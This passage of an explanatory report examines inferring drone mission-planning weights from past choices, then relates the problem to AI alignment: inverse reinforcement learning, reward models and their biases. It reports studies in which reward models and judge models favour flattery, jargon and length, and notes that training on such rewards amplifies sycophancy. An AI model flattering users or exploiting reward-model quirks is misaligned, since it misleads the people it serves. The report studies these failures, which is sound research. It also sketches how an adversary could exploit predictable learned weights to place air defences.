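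Requiring an exact match can be too strict. A supervisor who reroutes one drone may never have considered the others, but an exact match requires weights under which the planner would have chosen all the paths, and sometimes no such weights exist. Shi and colleagues offer a softer version that also handles several suggestions with different levels of confidence. It balances three aims: small changes to the weights, plans that score about as well as the suggestions, and few robots on paths that differ from the suggested ones.

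Both studies generated suggestions instead of collecting them from real supervisors. Shi and Sukhatme measured their method's accuracy and speed on random suggestions that it could reproduce. Shi and colleagues generated suggestions from preferences they had chosen, then checked whether the robots' new paths resembled the paths those preferences would produce. Their method came closer than two simpler searches or ignoring the suggestions. This shows that it can follow a supervisor who has stable weights and suggests exactly the paths that the software's own procedure would pick under them. People like those in Forest's experiment may not meet these conditions.

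Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiotemporal Attention-Augmented Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Task Allocation*, used inverse reinforcement learning to train simulated teams of 5 to 20 vehicles to complete 20 to 60 tasks. An optimisation algorithm, not a person, produced the demonstrations. The researchers wrote a reward by hand, with penalties for time and energy, and the method learned how to rescale it and what constant to add. It had no separate weights for time and energy to learn.

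The vehicles did better than teams trained with two standard methods. With 10 vehicles and 60 tasks, they scored 197 on average, compared with 170 for the better of those methods. Yin and colleagues calculated these scores with the original handwritten reward, so the result shows that demonstrations helped the vehicles learn the designers' task, but not whether the method could learn what a human planner wants.

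None of these studies describes a fielded system that learned its weights from a planner's choices. The software in the 2012 experiment came closest to real operations, since people had also used its screens to control small air and ground vehicles in real time. But its weights came from its designers or the settings people selected.

### Inferring a drone network's objectives from outside

Inverse optimization needs only the choices and a description of the options, so someone outside the headquarters can use it too. In the tutorial *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks*, partly funded by the U.S. Army Research Office, Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025) take the position of a radar operator tracking an enemy's drones. The operator wants to know whether the drones are coordinating and what each one's objective is.

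Snow and Krishnamurthy call a group of drones coordinated if none could do better by its own objective without making another do worse. The operator's signals change the constraints on the drones, and the operator records how they respond. Testing for coordination requires several responses under different constraints, because some set of objectives can always explain a single response, but there may be none that explains them all.

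The test comes from the economics of consumer choice, which also produced Afriat's index. Let α<sub>t</sub> be the list of prices that the constraint puts on different activities at time t, and β<sub>t</sub> a drone's response. The operator looks for a number u<sub>t</sub> and a positive number λ<sub>t</sub> for each time such that, for every pair of times s and t,

u<sub>s</sub> ≤ u<sub>t</sub> + λ<sub>t</sub> α<sub>t</sub>·(β<sub>s</sub> − β<sub>t</sub>).

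Each u is the drone's utility from one response. If a response from another time would have used fewer resources at time t and the drone didn't choose it, that response must have had a lower utility than the one it chose.

Suppose two activities have prices of 1 and 2. The drone does 4 units of the second activity at a cost of 8, when 4 units of the first would have cost 4. The prices then swap, and the drone switches to 4 units of the first activity, again at a cost of 8 instead of 4. The first response implies that its utility, u₁, is greater than the utility of the second response, u₂, and the second response implies the reverse. No fixed objective in which more of each activity is better can explain both responses.

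If suitable numbers exist for every drone, a linear program can find them, and a simple formula turns them into an objective for each drone. The operator can then use these objectives to predict what the network will do next. The objectives are only one possible explanation of the drones' behavior, as with any set of weights picked from a consistent set. Passing the test also doesn't prove that the drones are coordinating. The condition applies to each drone separately, so drones that face the same prices and consistently pursue their own objectives will pass even if they never communicate.

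An enemy could apply the same reasoning to vehicle assignments. If it knew the feasible plans in Missions 1 and 2 and saw the drones fly Q and R, it could also work out that r lies between 4/3 and 3. It could then place an air-defence battery where avoiding each minute of exposure takes more than 3 extra minutes of flight, and expect the drones to fly through the battery's range. Where avoiding each minute of exposure takes less than 4/3 extra minutes, it could expect the drones to go around and use up their endurance.

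An enemy who moves the batteries chooses which trade-offs the planner faces, and so can learn faster than from missions that arrive at random. By setting each new detour at the middle of the remaining range, the enemy could halve that range with each mission, narrowing it from 1.67 to about 0.05 in five missions. This relies on the strong assumption that the enemy knows every feasible route and measures exposure as the planning software does.

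It also assumes that r stays fixed and that nobody makes mistakes. A tired or inconsistent planner, or several planners with different priorities, would make the estimate less accurate. Planning software that uses the same learned weights in every mission removes that inconsistency, so its plans are more reliable for the commander but also easier for an enemy to predict.

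## When learned weights carry habit instead of intent

Learned weights describe how someone chose in the past, and those choices may reflect a closed route or an old routine as much as what the commander wanted. Software that applies the weights consistently helps a commander only if they capture the right priorities.

### Intent and habit

The US Army's *Mission Command* (2019) defines a commander's intent as a concise statement of an operation's purpose and its end state, the conditions the commander wants when the operation ends. It lets subordinates achieve the commander's results "even when the operation does not unfold as planned". The statement may also include key tasks, such as terrain the force must control, and it should be short enough for soldiers two levels down to remember. In one of the manual's examples, from 1864, General Sherman wrote back to General Grant to show that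 he understood his part in the campaign, which was to keep the Confederate general Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or Banks, another Union general. Sherman could still have used that purpose to decide what to do if his own plan had failed in the first week.

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) also has commanders and staffs revise plans continually as circumstances change, and describes command as "centralised intent and decentralised execution". According to the Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent*, Marine Corps doctrine calls for a statement of intent so that subordinates can depart from the original plan. The US Army requires subordinates to depart from the plan when their orders no longer fit the situation and they can't reach the commander in time.

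A habit is a regularity in past choices that doesn't follow from the intent behind them. Habit and intent can produce identical plans while conditions stay the same. For example, a planner who sends every drone north because the south is dangerous serves the intent until the danger passes. If the planner still sends every drone north after that, it is out of habit.

Even a correct weight is not the same as the commander's intent. Suppose the commander wants a bridge watched until a convoy has crossed. After the crossing, more watching has no value, but a fixed weight on unwatched minutes still penalizes plans that leave the bridge unwatched. Learned weights can at most lead the software to plans that serve the intent.

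### The case for trusting learned weights

A staff that wants to use learned weights could argue as follows:

1. The planner's past choices served the commander's intent.
2. The recorded features cover everything those choices depended on.
3. The recorded constraints show which plans were available.
4. The planner's errors were unrelated to the features.
5. New missions pose the same kinds of trade-offs as the old ones.

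So plans with the lowest cost under the learned weights will serve the intent in new missions too.

The conclusion more or less follows if all five premises hold and the missions varied enough to narrow down the weights. But a good fit doesn't confirm any of the premises.

It is doubtful that past choices served the intent, partly because each operation has its own intent and a file of assignments usually covers many operations. If a commander wanted speed in spring and concealment in autumn, the file mixes choices made for both purposes. People also add purposes of their own, as participants in Forest's experiment did when they applied their own risk tolerances. The US Army tells commanders to avoid undue caution, but an officer who will have to explain a lost drone may be more cautious. In Mission 3, a planner whose exchange rate is 2.5 will choose plan V, which takes 20 minutes longer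 than the plan preferred by a commander whose rate is 1.5. The file then records V, with no sign that the commander would have objected.

### The closed corridor

In ten missions, the planner sent drones north every time because the southern corridor to their targets was closed, but nobody recorded the closure. The northern route took 8 minutes longer than the southern one and had the same exposure.

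In the file, this looks like ten decisions to fly further for no benefit. If the only features are flight time and exposure, each choice has a suboptimality loss of 8 minutes at every value of r. An analyst who noticed the pattern might add a feature equal to 1 for plans that use the southern corridor and 0 for all others. Let s be its weight, measured in flight minutes. Each choice now requires

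F + 8 ≤ F + s, or s ≥ 8.

The total loss falls from 80 minutes to zero, which seems to reveal something about the planner. The software has learned to penalize going south by the equivalent of at least 8 extra minutes of flight.

How much flight time the staff loses after the corridor reopens depends on the rule for choosing s. If the staff started from a guess of zero, it would get s = 8, where the two routes tie. The incentre gives about 16, provided that flight time can't have a negative weight. With that value, the software would choose the northern route in every such mission and waste another 80 minutes over the next ten missions. If the intent was to reach the targets as soon as possible, the northern route served it during the closure, but the southern route would serve it afterwards.

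The closure can also distort the learned weights when the model has no southern feature. Suppose the northern routes had 2 minutes less exposure. The planner then seems to have accepted 8 minutes of flight to avoid 2 minutes of exposure, which requires r ≥ 4. Mission 2 limits r to 3, but there are ten of these northern missions, and they outweigh it. The suboptimality loss over all ten and Missions 1 and 2 is smallest at r = 4. This may be worse than a penalty on southern routes, which is at least visible in the list of weights. An inflated r looks like ordinary caution and also affects missions far from the corridor.

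Corrections can fix one error while introducing another. Suppose the weights are 1 on flight time, 2 on exposure and 16 on the southern corridor, and the planner changes a northern route back to the southern one. With a step size of 0.1, the simple update raises the weight on flight time to 1.8 and lowers the southern weight to 15.9. The software still proposes the northern route. After a second correction, the weights are 2.6 and 15.8, and it proposes the southern route. But r has fallen from 2 to 0.77, which no longer fits the planner's choice in Mission 1. The update changed the proposed route mostly by raising the weight on flight time, which affects every mission.

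If someone had recorded the airspace closure, the analyst would have treated the ten missions as forced choices and learned nothing about s from them. Relying on recorded constraints may be reasonable in a factory, where machine capacity rarely changes overnight, but it is riskier in mission planning because airspace can close for an afternoon.

Historical records can mislead in a similar way. When American paratroopers jumped into Sicily in July 1943, winds of up to 40 knots blew them far from their drop zones. They were trying to protect the landing force behind them, and could only do so by attacking whatever enemy positions they found in small groups. Someone with a record of where they were but not of the weather might conclude that they liked to fight in small, scattered groups.

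### What the planner knew about Mission 4

Mission 4 seemed to contradict Mission 1 because the planner chose W, with 18 minutes of exposure, over X, which had 6 minutes of exposure but took 12 minutes longer. If the planner knew that the air-defence site near W's route was out of action, and that site accounted for all 18 minutes, then W was better than X on both features and the choice fits any positive exchange rate. This removes the limit r ≤ 1 and restores the range from 4/3 to 3.

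The site doesn't even need to account for most of the exposure. If k of W's 18 minutes came from the disabled site, and none of X's did, choosing W requires

45 + (18 − k)r ≤ 57 + 6r, or r ≤ 12/(12 − k), for k below 12.

At k = 3, the limit is 4/3, which is just enough to agree with Mission 1. A 3-minute error in the recorded exposure can therefore explain the whole contradiction.

A choice should be interpreted using what the planner believed at the time. If the report about the site was wrong, W was a dangerous plan, but choosing it doesn't show that the planner cared little about danger. Updating the archive later with better intelligence would make the inference worse, so the staff should keep the threat picture the planner used.

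One missing report of this kind does limited harm. But if planners regularly hear by telephone that a site is down, and the file never includes those calls, their choices will repeatedly look bolder than they were. The estimate of r will then tend to be too low, and adding more missions to the file won't correct this.

### The same intent under new conditions

The Lightning Press' *Mission Command*, a publisher's summary of the Army manual, mentions that a route may become impassable or units may use up supplies faster than expected, surprises that doctrine treats as normal.

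Learned weights can become wrong when supplies change, because the right exchange rate depends partly on what is scarce. When batteries are plentiful, flying 2 extra minutes to avoid a minute of exposure may be worthwhile. If the unit has used most of its batteries, a drone may need those 2 minutes to stay over the target. The right value of r has then fallen, although the commander's intent is the same. A planner who understands the purpose will notice this. Software with a fixed r needs either a feature for remaining endurance or someone to change the weight, and plans from months with full battery stocks contain little evidence about how to set the weight when batteries are short.

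### Errors that look like preferences

Random slips leave contradictions in a planner's choices, but an error that depends on a feature may not. A planner may want to trade at r = 2 but use a map that exaggerates the reach of air defences, so that every minute of exposure counts as a minute and a half. This planner will choose exactly like someone with r = 3 and an accurate map. The choices are consistent and the model fits them perfectly, but the estimate of r is 50% too high. A planner with r = 1 who counts every minute of exposure as three would make the same choices.

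Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is far more general. They divide a person's behaviour into a set of goals and a decision procedure, which turns the goals into choices and contains all of the person's biases and limitations. (They call the procedure a "planner", a word this report uses for the person.) They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so observing more behaviour can't help.

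Their first result, which has a one-line proof, is that behaviour alone rules out no goal. Any goal fits the observed behaviour perfectly when paired with a decision procedure that ignores goals and always produces that behaviour. Drawing on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, they add that whatever a machine does in this state of ignorance, its regret under some possible goal is at least half the worst possible regret.

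The obvious reply is that such explanations are silly, and that a preference for simple explanations would get rid of them. Armstrong and Mindermann test this by measuring complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Three silly explanations turn out to be very short:

- The person has no goals and follows a fixed routine.
- The person's only goal is to do exactly what they do, and they are fully rational about it.
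- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always picks the option they like least.

Each of these explanations needs a description of the behaviour and a few extra instructions. Any other complete explanation must also generate the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter.

Reversing the true explanation gives another that fits the same choices. Suppose the planner in Missions 1 and 2 wants the lowest value of F + 2E and finds it. A planner who wants the highest value but reliably picks the lowest by mistake would also choose Q and R. A program describing this second planner needs little more than two extra minus signs. Planning software based on the second explanation would maximize F + 2E and return P and S.

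Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, in what they call a conjecture, that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the silly ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures and individuals. The results about simplicity depend on a reasonable choice of programming language. One could design a language that gives the true explanation the shortest code, but only by knowing that explanation first.

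The theorem is less of a problem for planning software with a short list of features, because the analyst has already assumed that the planner is trying to reduce flight time and exposure and mostly succeeds. That excludes all the explanations above. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind *normative*, because they concern what a person's goals are likely to be and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People routinely make them about one another, but they come from outside the data. Assuming that the planner mostly succeeds still doesn't distinguish r = 3 from r = 2 with an exaggerated map, and the two values favour different routes whenever avoiding a minute of exposure adds between 2 and 3 minutes of flight.

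### Adding evidence from outside the choices

Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair". They hope that a few minimal assumptions, combined with enough data, will be sufficient.

The logit model assumes that errors are random, which is false when someone repeats the same mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans and colleagues that instead models particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and estimates them together with the person's preferences. A headquarters could sometimes measure a bias directly, for example by asking the planner to estimate the exposure on routes where it is already known. If the estimates are consistently 50% too high, an apparent r of 3 is corrected to 2. This correction assumes that the planner overestimated exposure by the same proportion on real missions, and that the overestimate was a mistake rather than a deliberate safety margin.

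Data from varied settings help with the corridor when the file records what varied. Suppose the corridor reopens and the planner flies south in two missions where the northern route would have taken 5 minutes longer. These choices require s ≤ 5, which contradicts s ≥ 8. If the file still doesn't record the closure, the suboptimality loss is smallest at s = 8, because ten missions outweigh two. If it does, only the two open missions count and the upper limit is 5. Varied data don't help with an exaggerated map, because the planner uses the same map in every mission.

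Variation in detour length can at least show that a penalty looks suspicious. If the ten detours had added between 3 and 40 minutes, and the planner had taken all of them, s would have to be at least 40. People normally give up a preference when the detour gets long enough. When the estimate rises with every longer detour and no choice sets an upper limit, the avoided option was probably unavailable.

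An analyst could also learn rules separately from weights, as Holani and colleagues did for their synthetic planner, but that would not be enough here. A learned rule to avoid the south would persist after the corridor reopened, just as a learned penalty would, unless the rule depended on whether the corridor was open. In that case, someone would have to record the corridor's status.

The commander's stated intent is another source of evidence, and it is often in the same file as the plan. An analyst can use it to question weights that nothing in it would justify, such as a large penalty on one compass direction, although it won't contain a value for r. The analyst can then ask the planner about the south, much as the interview at Dow exposed two wrong readings of the weights there.

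Statements of intent have weaknesses too. The Marine Corps Association reports that the staff who train Marine headquarters have seen commanders struggle to write them. A vague paragraph about defeating the enemy quickly with minimal losses is compatible with almost any trade-off between speed and losses. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's accounts of their own values change with details as trivial as the order of the questions. The US Army advises commanders to deliver the intent in person where possible, so that subordinates can clear up specific points immediately. An analyst can also ask about specific points in person, and "the corridor is open again, would you still go round?" is much easier to answer than "what is your value for s?"

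### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Deleting every weight that the stated intent doesn't explain would be a mistake. Holani and colleagues give the example of a factory planner who knows from experience that mixing too many product families in one facility causes bottlenecks, but who may never express this as a rule. The planner's reluctance to mix products serves the factory's purpose, even though it would seem odd to an outsider.

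Suppose the planner keeps sending drones north after the corridor reopens. This might be habit, or the planner might know that fog gathers in the southern valley most mornings, or that nobody can recover a drone that comes down there. A short statement of intent is too brief to include such details, and the commander may not know them. In the record, this knowledge and an outdated routine both appear as s ≥ 8.

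Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, give a broader reason to respect experience. They agree with Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist, that war can't be reduced to technical calculation. In their view, a good commander grasps a confused situation as a whole and sees what matters in it, an ability that develops through education and repeated practice. If they are right, past decisions may reflect more wisdom than the people who made them could explain.

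But the same argument counts against learned weights. If the skill lies in recognising when a situation is unusual, fixed weights will reproduce the commander's usual choices and lose the exceptions, which may have been the best ones. The expertise that the weights are learned from could also decline. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people in high-stakes settings accepted automated recommendations between 60% and 80% of the time, even when these were demonstrably wrong. Planners who accept most proposals get less practice at judging plans. The article is mainly a conceptual argument and doesn't test planning software, but this concern is plausible.

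A cautious approach is to ask the planner about an unexplained weight before deciding whether to keep it, since it may reflect both a good reason and a habit. If the planner says the reason is fog, the staff can add visibility as a feature, and the software will then choose southern flights on clear days. If nobody can think of a reason, a few low-risk southern flights would take little effort and might show whether there is one.

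### Whose intent is in the file

Field Marshal Slim, whom the US Army quotes, wrote that dozens of operation orders went out in his name during the Second World War, but that he never wrote one because others on his staff did it better. He always drafted the intention himself, which was usually the shortest paragraph and in his view the most important. A modern headquarters that worked this way would have hundreds of assignments made by staff officers and a few paragraphs stating intent, written by the commander. Inverse optimization would learn its weights only from the staff's assignments.

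The staff's weights could still be good if the staff understood the commander's intent, but there is usually more than one commander to consider. In Army doctrine, each commander's intent fits within the intent of the commander two levels up. A brigade commander might want to save the drones' flight time for an attack next week, while a company commander wants them overhead today. Plans made at company level can fully satisfy the company commander and still teach the software to use flight time that the brigade needs.

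The problem is worse after a change of command. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* describes an ideal in which any successor immediately grasps the mission's purpose and carries on without disruption. A planner using learned weights would also continue without disruption, but it would keep applying the predecessor's trade-offs.

Suppose the old commander approved 40 detours that each added 24 minutes of flight to avoid 10 minutes of exposure, so r was at least 2.4. The new commander turns down detours that add only 16 minutes to avoid the same 10 minutes of exposure, so r is now at most 1.6. If every mission counts equally, the suboptimality loss is smallest at r = 2.4 until the new commander has turned down more than 40 such detours. Until then, the software will keep proposing detours that the new commander doesn't want. Splitting the file at the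 handover avoids this but leaves very little data at first. Giving older missions less influence is a compromise, although it would also reduce the influence of older evidence about the fog in the southern valley.

The new commander may not know there is anything to change. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat warn that political and ethical choices can become hidden in a system's design, so that commanders no longer see them or know who made them. A weight on minutes flown over a village is such a choice. If the staff learned it from plans made under a previous commander, the new commander is answerable for flights that follow a trade-off they were never asked to approve.

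### Software that imitates a commander

Some projects aim to reproduce how a commander decides. In *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, the journalist Chen reported in 2024 that researchers at China's National Defence University had built a "virtual commander" for large computer war games. According to the report, it mirrors human commanders' experience, thought patterns, personality and even flaws. It has supreme command in the simulated wars, but the researchers confine it to a laboratory because only the Central Military Commission of the Communist Party may mobilise China's armed forces.

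The research itself sounds more modest. *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025) addresses the difficulty of running many campaign simulations when a person has to make the commander's decisions. Its abstract describes a framework with separate models of thinking and behaviour, based on a theory of how people decide in natural settings. The abstract names no individual commander, mentions no file of past decisions from which the software learned, and gives no test results. Jia also led the team in Chen's report, so the two accounts probably concern the same project. Neither shows that the software accurately reproduces a real person's choices.

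It is also not evidence about command in the field. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* says outsiders lack the systematic and reliable information needed to measure how far the Chinese military has integrated AI. It describes AI-enabled battlefield command as a distant prospect.

The idea dates back to at least 2001, when *Commander Behavior and Course of Action Selection in JWARS* (Vakas, Prince and colleagues) described a prototype for the Joint Warfare System, an American military simulation. Part of the prototype simulated the campaign forward to predict where each combination of attacking, defending and withdrawing would lead, then rated the results on factors such as losses, supplies and distance from the objective. It chose a manoeuvre using a weighted combination of four criteria: the best possible outcome, avoidance of the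 worst outcome, success in the most cases and the best average outcome.

A second part adjusted the scoring to suit a commander's personality. Hand-written rules turned the commander's scores on the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which places people on four scales such as introverted to extroverted, into attitudes to risk and to various consequences. Personality made up only part of the final score. A commander with overwhelming force and orders to attack would seldom refuse, but might wait for more supplies or better information.

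Vakas and colleagues found that changing the personality scores considerably changed the course of action the prototype chose. This shows that the rules had an effect, but not that real officers with those scores would decide the same way. The researchers expected it to take several years to develop data that most analysts would find credible.

Their design, however, stores doctrine and personality in separate sets of rules, so an analyst can switch the personality off to see what it changes. Learned weights don't allow this. An r of 2.5 learned from one commander's missions, for example, combines the caution that the orders required with whatever caution the commander added.

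## The same problem in AI alignment

Developers of language models also need an objective that nobody can write down. Few people could give a formula for a helpful answer, but most can pick the better of two answers. Developers collect such choices, infer a scoring rule from them and train the model to give answers that score well. Researchers in *AI alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, have therefore met many of the same difficulties as a staff trying to infer objective weights from old missions.

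| Planning software | AI alignment |
|---|---|
| Weights on features | Reward function, or reward model |
| Plan | Sequence of actions, or an answer |
| Search for the lowest cost | Training for the highest reward |
| File of past plans | Demonstrations |
| Correction to a proposal | Choice between two answers |
| Consistent set | All reward functions that fit the data |
| Planner | Demonstrator or annotator |
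| Commander | The people the system should serve |

A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, so the mathematics carries over with little change.

### Rewards from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning deals with sequences of decisions. A drone in state s takes an action a, which leads to a new state s′ with some probability, and then it acts again. A policy π picks the action in each state, and a reward function R gives each state a number. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell set out the inverse problem, which is to find reward functions that make a given policy optimal.

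Let V(s) be the total reward that the policy collects from state s onwards, with each later step multiplied by a further discount factor γ below 1. The policy is optimal if, in every state, its action leads to states at least as valuable on average as any other action would. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition from standard theory:

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), for every state s and action a.

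V is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so these inequalities are linear in the rewards, just as the comparison of plans Q and P was linear in the weights. Many reward functions satisfy all the inequalities, including one that is zero everywhere, a problem Ng and Russell call *degeneracy*. They suggest choosing the reward function that separates the observed policy most clearly from the alternatives, which is similar to choosing the incentre.

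Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert's, measured by the expert's own reward function, even though the algorithm may never recover that function. Similarly, low regret in online inverse optimization doesn't guarantee that the learned weights match the planner's.

### Reward models from pairwise choices

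For language models, developers usually train a *reward model*, a neural network that gives a score W(q, a) to answer a to question q. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the standard formula for the probability that a person prefers answer a₁ to answer a₂:

P(a₁ preferred to a₂) = σ(W(q, a₁) − W(q, a₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>).

This is the logit model with two options and β absorbed into the scale of the scores. If two answers score 3 and 1, the model predicts that people will pick the first 88% of the time. Developers adjust the network to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

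The second stage corresponds to the forward problem. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from a fixed starting model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also describes a simpler alternative, *best-of-N*, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N puts more optimization pressure on the reward model because the winning score is more extreme.

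Scores of 103 and 101 would also give 88%, so choices between answers to the same question cannot reveal a constant added to every answer's score. In the same way, minutes over the village cancelled out when every plan had 6 of them. The unknown constant is harmless if the developer only ranks answers to the same question, but it would matter if the developer used the scores to compare answers to different questions or to withhold any answer that scored below 50.

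### Differences that no amount of data can reveal

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what remains unknown about a reward function given unlimited data of several kinds. They allow the reward for a step to depend on the state before it, the action and the state after it. In that setting, two kinds of change to the reward function have no effect on demonstrations.

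The first is *potential shaping*. If a drone gains 10 points whenever it enters a valley and loses 10 whenever it leaves, then without discounting, a route that starts and ends outside the valley gains nothing overall. More generally, we can assign any number Φ(s) to each state s and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Over an endless route, the discounted additions sum to −Φ(start), which is the same for every route from that starting point, so the ranking of routes doesn't change.

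The second moves reward between the possible outcomes of a step while keeping its average the same. Suppose a drone that flies through the valley has a 50% chance of detection. One reward function subtracts 10 points for detection and nothing for getting through unseen, and another does the reverse. The average loss is 5 under both, so the valley beats a detour that loses 6. If the enemy then removes some sensors and the chance of detection falls to 10%, the valley's average loss becomes 1 under the first function and 9 under the second, so the detour is now better under the second. Demonstrations from before the change fit both functions, even though the second penalizes getting through unseen instead of detection.

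Skalse and colleagues prove that demonstrations from the usual models of noisy planners determine the reward function up to these two kinds of change. Demonstrations from perfect planners are consistent with a wider range of reward functions. The ambiguity is harmless if the learned reward function only has to produce an optimal policy in the same environment, because any function that fits the demonstrations will do that. But if the environment changes, the learned rewards can imply almost anything wherever actions have different consequences.

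Comparisons can reveal more, and noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones. Under the logit model, an analyst who knows β can use how often the planner picks the worse plan to work out how much worse it is, whereas a planner who never errs reveals only which plan is better. The order alone doesn't determine preferences when outcomes are uncertain, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C may or may not prefer B to a coin toss between A and C.

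This advantage depends on errors having exactly the logit form and on seeing each comparison many times. Combining data sources helps if they leave different parts of the objective undetermined, but within one environment most sources leave similar parts undetermined. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest adding data from several environments, the same remedy as varying the missions.

### When the model of the person is wrong

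All these results assume that people choose as the algorithm supposes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when they don't. An algorithm that assumes perfect choices tolerates no departure from that assumption. The two standard noisy models tolerate several kinds of departure, but not even a slight error in the discount factor or in the probabilities of each action's outcomes. Such an error can leave the learned reward function nearly unrelated to the true one, at a distance of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

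Potential shaping helps explain how a slight error can do so much damage. The additions cancel only under the discount factor used to construct them. Under a slightly different one, each step leaves a remainder equal to Φ(s′) times the difference between the two factors. The data do not limit the size of Φ, so the remainder can be large.

These are worst cases, and some are unlikely to occur. Skalse and Abate also prove that arbitrarily small changes in observed behaviour can lead to large errors, but the proof uses reward functions they consider unlikely, which are very close to zero and describe a person who hardly cares about anything. They also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, in which wrong models of human choice led to large errors in the inferred rewards and better models reduced them.

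They also cite a result that is more relevant to planning. Freedman and co-authors found that a wrong list of the options a person had can be catastrophic. The unrecorded closure of the southern corridor caused an error of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that estimating people's biases from the same choices is not a general solution either.

### Incidental features in reward models

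An annotator may pick an answer because it is correct when it also happens to be long. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested how strongly reward models respond to five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate it. They then had the model reverse the change, so that both versions had been rewritten and differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

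The researchers compared these judgments with scores from four reward models, all trained on the same preference data. The models scored the list version higher in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version higher in 60.1%. The figure for lists alone overstates the problem, because people liked the lists too, and the models' scores went against the majority in only about 15% of those pairs. The scores went against the majority in more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, and in 39.4% on average across all five features.

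Three commercial language models acting as judges had similar problems, favouring the flattering version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. All seven models are old by late-2026 standards, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

The training data may be part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two had any. If nothing else separated the answers, fitting the formula to that rate would give jargon a bonus of about 0.18 points. Even with a bonus that small, best-of-N would choose the answer with jargon every time the candidates were otherwise equal. Planning software also maximises a score, so it can turn a small weight on the southern corridor into a rule in the same way.

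*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted an incidental feature, a flattering phrase, at the start of 80% of the chosen answers in a training set and 20% of the rejected ones. If they added it to each answer independently, the chosen answer had the phrase in 94% of the pairs where only one answer did. In the test data, 30% of both chosen and rejected answers had the phrase, so a reward model that relied on it would make mistakes. The test recreates the corridor problem, in which an accidental pattern holds throughout the file and then stops.

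The same researchers built a reward model meant to ignore such features. On mathematical answers, its average score barely changed with length (the standard deviation across groups of answers was 0.03). Standard reward models' scores varied much more and tended to fall for longer answers, so the direction of a length bias evidently depends on the data.

Removing an incidental feature can do harm, as deleting the weight that reflected fog in the southern valley would have. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) looked for flattery in three sets of human choices, using a grader that accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Penalizing all agreement would therefore penalize some good answers.

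Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models with extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer was marked as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell modestly, from 39.4% to 32.5%, and performance on a general benchmark held up. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting for one feature can push the language model towards correlated features, such as flattery or a confident tone. It also cites two corrections for length that more than doubled the failure rate on questions where annotators favoured the longer answer.

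### Treating the stated objective as evidence

If choices are ambiguous, a designer could write the reward function by hand, as Beard and colleagues did with their weight of 0.25. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) calls such a function a *proxy* and proposes that the system treat it as evidence about the true reward function rather than take it literally. The reasoning is that the designer picked the proxy because it led to good behaviour in the situations they had in mind.

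Suppose a staff tries r = 2 on Missions 1 and 2, is satisfied when the software returns Q and R, and writes that value down. Any r between 4/3 and 3 would have produced the same two plans, so on this reading the number 2 carries no more information than the choices of Q and R did. The same is true of a weight of zero on minutes over villages if no plan went near a village.

The software therefore keeps a probability distribution over the true weights and avoids plans whose true cost is very uncertain. If a village were on the shortest route, it would plan a route around the village or wait for advice. This seems sensible for villages, but software that avoids everything new may be of little use to a unit that has just moved to a new area.

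*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to several proxies. Designers write a separate reward function for each environment, and the method looks for true rewards that would explain all of them. The researchers report that this reduces the burden on designers and improves performance. Similarly, a staff could set r separately for each of five missions instead of searching for one value that suits all five.

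*Assistance games* also include the person in the problem. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function, but only the person knows the goal. The assistant's success depends on the true goal, not the person's rating, so the assistant gains nothing by fooling the person. It also has a reason to ask questions, whereas training on ratings of single answers discourages asking them.

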